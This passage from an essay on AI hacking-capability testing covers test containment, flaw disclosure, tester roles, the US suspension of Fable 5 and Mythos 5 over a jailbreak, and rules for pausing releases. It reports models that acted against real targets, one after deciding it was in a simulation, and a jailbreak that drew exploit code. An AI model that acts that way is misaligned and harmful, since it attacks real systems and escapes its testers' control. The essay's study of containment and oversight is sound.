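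Another problem with realistic tests is that a model may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. During one of the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

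Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may turn out to be false. Clear instructions help, but a model might ignore them, so containment has to work even if the model behaves badly. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

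### What containment costs

Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own security, but by its own account that work missed the tests, above all those run by outsiders. Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- run the test in an isolated environment, normally without internet access, and check the isolation before every test
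- have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close human supervision
- confirm that each task can be solved
- state which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

Making the tests safe took much longer than a typical round of testing. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and announced on 31 August that the external ones had resumed, after a pause that Reuters reports lasted "several weeks". Most of the safety work does not have to be repeated for every model, so a rule requiring measurement would cause much less delay if secure facilities were ready before it took effect.

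The computing cost is easier to estimate. OpenAI reported an overhead of roughly 20% for its monitoring, though this varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, monitoring 299 attempts at Zero Energy would add about $10,000 to the $50,000 cost of the attempts, a small amount for a large developer. The engineers and the secure facility probably cost much more, and a tester has to pay for them even if it runs only a few tests.

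Universities and small nonprofits may therefore be unable to test the strongest models at full ability. They can still test public models with the safeguards on, since Anthropic's new conditions do not apply to those tests, but the results would show only what ordinary users can get. Strict security would leave fewer people able to check a developer's most important claims and make developers depend on the same few testers. When Irregular paused the affected tests in July, it was working for at least three large AI companies.

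Having few testers does not guarantee that they are careful, either. UK AISI is a government body with its own security team, and it had the highest published rate of accidents. This supports inspecting or licensing testers, whoever employs them. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* on 3 August that the US government had settled the details of its own voluntary programme of hacking tests, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their accidents.

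### Why delaying release does not solve the problem

A release delay cannot prevent accidents during testing, and no rule about releases would have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A rule that required developers to produce a measurement by a fixed date could even make accidents more likely, because it would give them a reason to test in facilities that were not ready.

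Cancelling the tests would be worse, because the developer's staff and automated agents would go on using the model without knowing what it could do. The accidents of 2026 did limited damage, while criminals with an untested model could do far more. The accidents are a good reason to make testing safer rather than to skip it before release.

Deciding how secure a test must be is difficult because it depends on the ability that the test has not yet measured. UK AISI admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision. Astra's jump in ability over its predecessor suggests that testers should prepare for a new model to be much better at hacking than the last one. They could begin with easy tests in a sealed environment and allow more realistic ones only after the early results showed that the containment was strong enough.

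### Reporting the flaws that tests uncover

A test that goes well can still leave testers with dangerous information. On 1 September OpenAI was still disclosing the two zero-days from Astra's tests to the software's maintainers. The review of the Hugging Face incident found other previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the vendor.

Anyone who steals the test records could use the flaws they describe until the maintainers publish a patch and people install it. Testers therefore have to protect those records about as carefully as the model itself. They also need staff who can confirm that a flaw is real, find the right maintainer and explain the problem. As models improve, one round of tests may produce more reports than a small group of volunteer maintainers can handle.

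Testers should have to report each flaw to the software's maintainers promptly, but the developer should be allowed to release the model before every flaw is patched if its safeguards keep the public from using it to find the same flaws. If every release had to wait for all the patches, the slowest maintainer would determine the release date. Testers should also be forbidden to withhold flaws for their own use, since a government that both tests models and spies on foreign computers would have an obvious reason to do so.

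## Who should run the tests, and who may stop a release?

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its staff, private testing organisations, UK AISI and the US government had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Three days after the release, the US government forced the company to withdraw the model. The testers had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, and no law settled who should decide what a bad result meant.

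### Four kinds of tester

A developer can test its own model, hire an outside company, bring in independent evaluators who work much as employees do, or give the model to a government body to test.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, from early in training | None | Knows the model best | Chooses what to publish | First answer on Astra within days |
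| Hired testers, such as Irregular | Whatever the developer agrees to give | Weak, because the developer is the customer | Specialists with their own private tests | The contract may limit what they publish | Usually 48 to 72 hours a round |
| Embedded evaluators, such as METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Depends on who pays them and who can end their access | High, but few people can do the work | They see trade secrets, so they need an agreed right to publish | Can begin before the model is finished |
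| A government body, such as UK AISI or CAISI | Voluntary, unless a law requires it | Free of the company, but exposed to politics | Builds its own cyber ranges and can consult intelligence agencies | Can use classified information, and may publish little | A few days to a month |

Developers will always test their own models, because they need the results to decide which safeguards the models need. They can judge their own models strictly, as OpenAI did when it rated its model Critical. But on the same day, OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough, and it didn't need anyone else to agree.

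Hired testers work quickly, but their rounds may be too short for the strongest models. Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a 48-hour round leaves time for only one such run. Irregular could start many runs at once, but it would not have time to learn from the first batch and try again.

Embedded evaluators can check things that other outsiders have to take on trust, such as which runs the developer left out and whether the version it tested is the one it will sell. But they usually work at the developer's invitation, so a developer that dislikes their findings can end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevents it.

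Of the four, only a government body can also have the power to compel access, but it has its own conflicts of interest. Months before it suspended Fable 5, the Trump administration quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". When a government tests the product of a company it is in a dispute with, people will doubt a bad result even if it is correct.

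Amodei would accept either a government agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers could add staff faster than an agency, but if developers choose their own, lenient testers will get more business. The regulator could avoid this by assigning a tester to each model and collecting the fee itself. A sensible arrangement would have the developer test the model first, evaluators with inside access check its work, and a public body publish the verdict. The events of June show what can go wrong when the public body has no settled procedure for doing so.

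### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and the government had begun to disagree over access to Mythos before Fable 5 was released. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

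Then researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of every developer's frontier models. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also makes its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to harm it.

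The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

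As written, the order would have left an American criminal free to use Fable 5, because export controls restrict people by nationality, which has little to do with whether they intend to break into a computer. But the officials wanted a complete withdrawal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to come down, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

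Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The letter relied on powers that Congress had not designed for software that people use over the internet, and courts had previously treated published code as protected speech, but Anthropic obeyed the order.

The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak gave an attacker. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the government has not published them. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* noted that little information about Amazon's findings had been released. Anthropic's account is more detailed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Three less capable models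 found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested eight other models on the demonstration, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest models.

Anthropic chose and ran those comparisons itself, with its most valuable product at stake. But cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. Anthropic has the stronger argument on the public evidence.

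The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that some officials had a different complaint, accusing Anthropic of ignoring an executive order by launching Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it. The order was a week old and the review was voluntary, so the complaint was more about courtesy than danger.

Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that no company could meet that demand, because the skill is dual-use. Anthropic could either allow requests that rely on it or make the model much less useful for programming.

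Anthropic eventually found a narrower repair, training a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. As thezvi had expected, though on a smaller scale, the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes and asked for more. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards too, its tests gave little support to the suspension. CAISI has not published a report, so outsiders have only the two parties' descriptions of its view.

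On 26 June the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the letter that ended the controls, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

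### What an agreed measurement would have changed

Riegler and colleagues describe the whole dispute as one about measurement: how much the jailbreak added, compared with what, and which part of the system added it. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known how to find out. Anthropic's severity scale, published afterwards, gives a jailbreak the lowest rating if freely available tools can do the same thing. CAISI could have given the same task to a few public models, probably within a day or two, and published the scores.

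If CAISI had confirmed Anthropic's comparison, the government would have struggled to justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. If CAISI had found that Fable 5 did something the other models could not, Anthropic's complaint would have looked much weaker. Either result would have been more useful to the public than conflicting claims from an official and a company.

An agreed scale would also have given the engineers a target. A better condition would have been that testers with a stated budget obtain nothing through the jailbreak that they could not get from an older public model. Requiring proof that nobody will ever get past a safeguard is unworkable, because no number of tests can provide it. A blocking rate alone is also a poor target, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says the few answers that do get through may lack the detail an attacker needs,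 and a tester could check that.

The most likely effect of measurement would have been a shorter suspension, or one limited to the foreign organisations that officials were worried about. The officials had lost some trust in Anthropic over the list of Mythos users, and measurement would not have restored it. Nor would it have changed the NSA's view if the agency wanted controls regardless of what Amazon found.

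### The American framework that nobody outside can read

The executive order that Anthropic was accused of ignoring dates from 2 June. Its central instruction, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, is for several agencies, including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the NSA, to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.

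The order expressly creates no licence and no duty to seek approval, as Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* points out. But ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed approval. Late in June, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review after seeing a rival lose its best product in one evening.

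The agencies finished the framework in early August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House decided not to publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement.

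People briefed on the government's review process described parts of it to Axios. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies take part. The models stay in high-security storage during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them. The government prefers to receive models that are nearly ready for release, which is sound testing practice.

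Open-weight models are entirely exempt. This spares small developers and academics a burden, but open-weight releases are the only kind that a developer cannot take back. CAISI's test of Kimi K3 in July shows that the government can assess an open-weight model before its weights are released if the developer cooperates.

Rozen asked the White House in August which metrics it would use and how it would report the results, but an official gave no details. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to President Trump on 9 September. They accepted that the government might need to keep parts of its rules secret, but objected that Congress was trying to write AI laws without seeing those rules, and that sharing them only with the largest companies could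 entrench those companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a concern that companies outside the meeting may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. No report of its publication had appeared by early December.

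Preventing contamination is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide the metric, the pass mark or the number of attempts. An enemy can find out which released models fall just below the pass mark by using them, so any fear of revealing this is not a good reason for officials to keep the pass mark secret.

A secret threshold also makes favouritism hard to detect. If the government cleared one company's model and delayed another's, outsiders could not tell whether the second was more dangerous. The administration could publish its thresholds in general terms, along with the error rates of its tests, while keeping the test tasks and any unpatched flaws secret.

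The administration has since moved further towards cooperation with the industry. On 29 September it announced an accord with six frontier developers. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this approach over regulation at the announcement. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a body to write their own safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could draw on the people who know the models best, but it would also let the companies choose the standards they must meet, unless someone outside the industry had to approve them.

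### Powers to stop a release

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability in the European market. Developers do not need approval before launch, so the power matters most when the office learns of a danger early or acts quickly after launch.

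The office faces the same difficulty American officials faced in June. A company that loses access to Europe will ask what it must achieve to regain it. The Act elsewhere requires "high-risk" systems, a separate category, to withstand deliberate manipulation, but it gives no working definition of how well they must do so. The EU has also postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

In the United States, three major proposals were before members of Congress on 4 December, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

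| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A developer must have approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

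The MONITOR Act differs most when the regulator is slow. An overworked office delays every model, including the harmless ones, if developers need approval, but it lets the dangerous ones through if the government has to act to block a release. The better default depends on how many models are dangerous and how much harm a release does before anyone can reverse it. This is a reason to treat open-weight models more strictly, since a mistaken approval can't be undone, while a mistaken refusal only delays the release.

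The SAFE AI Act would combine two of the four testing arrangements by giving its evaluators both inside access and the government's authority. This would address the complaint that embedded evaluators depend on a company's goodwill. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. Congress would do better to require the regulator to update its thresholds than to write today's thresholds into the law.

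Amodei's proposal is close to these bills. He would require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model only for those reasons, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. When Anthropic lost Fable 5 to the June order, it repeated that it wanted the government to have such a power, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". That position is consistent with opposing the order, which came with no published evidence and no procedure for contesting it. thezvi took a similar view in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, arguing that the White House needs to be able to take a model offline but had no good reason to do so here.

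OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare across companies, third-party audits, and a condition on government purchases. In its comments on the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these requirements depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and will take years to build. Amodei's plan and the three bills also depend on them, and a legislature cannot create a reliable test of hacking ability by requiring one.

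This is a reason to put the powers into law in stages. The duty to give testers access and publish the results could begin at once, since it would provide the experience needed to improve the tests. Until the tests' error rates are known, the power to block a release should be reserved for clear cases, such as a model that breaks into hardened systems and has weak safeguards.

### How long a pause should last

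Testers and governments have published or proposed windows of very different lengths.

| Window | Length |
|---|---|
| A typical round of tests by Irregular | 2 to 3 days |
| OpenAI's first tests of Astra | A few days |
| Government review that some in the industry wanted | 14 days |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls | 18 days |
| OpenAI's tests of Astra, from first warning to verdict | About 25 days |
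| Government review under the June order | Up to 30 days |
| Government review in the May draft of the order | Up to 90 days |

BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, gives the figures for the May draft and the industry's request. Thirty days looks about right for a first measurement. OpenAI needed slightly less time for the most thorough assessment of hacking ability anyone has described, and it already knew the model. Fourteen days would be enough for automated tests but would leave experts little time to study a surprising result. Ninety days would be longer than the 64 days the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match a publicly available closed model.

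The length of a review also determines how many testers a government needs. If each of the six developers in the accord submitted four models a year, the government would be testing about two models at any time with 30-day reviews (24 × 30 ÷ 365) and about six with 90-day reviews. The longer reviews would require roughly three times as many people and secure computers if each review took the same amount of work per day.

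A pause of fixed length lets everyone plan, and officials cannot extend it out of dislike for a company. But it ends on the same day whether the model is harmless or dangerous, and a developer could run out the time by delaying testers' working access. A hold that lasts until the developer meets certain conditions avoids both problems, but it can go on forever if the conditions are vague or impossible, as the demand for unbeatable safeguards was.

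A pause for measurement can have a fixed length because measurement has a natural end. Work on safeguards does not, so a pause for that work should last until specified conditions are met. A regulator could give testers 30 days, starting when they have a near-final model and everything they need to test it. If they report nothing above the threshold in that time, the developer may release a closed model, and the tests can continue. If they have not finished testing an open-weight model, the regulator should be able to extend the period once, provided it publishes its reasons.

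If the model is above the threshold, the hold would continue until the model passes a test that the regulator announced beforehand. For example, it might pass if testers tried 299 times to get a working exploit past the safeguards and failed every time, which would be enough to rule out a 1% success rate for the kinds of attack they tried. The regulator should not be able to raise the pass mark after the developer has met it, and the developer should be able to appeal to a court.

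Even a well-designed hold needs a review date, because an open-weight model may catch up in the meantime. The regulator could review every hold after 60 days and ask whether anyone else has reached the same ability and whether defenders are still fixing flaws at a useful rate. A model far ahead of everything else might justify a longer hold, but the regulator should have to explain what it expects the extra weeks to achieve.
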